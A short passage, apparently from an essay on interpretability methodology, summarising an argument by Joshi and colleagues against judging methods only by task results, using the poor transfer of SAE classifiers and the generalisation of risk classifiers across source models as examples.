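Joshi and colleagues discuss the view, which they attribute to Neel Nanda and others, that interpretability researchers should choose practical tasks and judge methods by the results instead of requiring causal proof. They reply that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first task and fail on the second. They see the poor transfer of SAE classifiers as an example, because the training data didn't determine which features would generalise.

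For a risk classifier, the disagreement matters most in untested settings. An operator can check whether a classifier works on a particular source model by measuring its accuracy on labelled outputs from that model, without knowing what the features mean. But to predict which new models or prompting styles will make the classifier less accurate, the operator needs to know why each feature correlates with risk and what would weaken that correlation.
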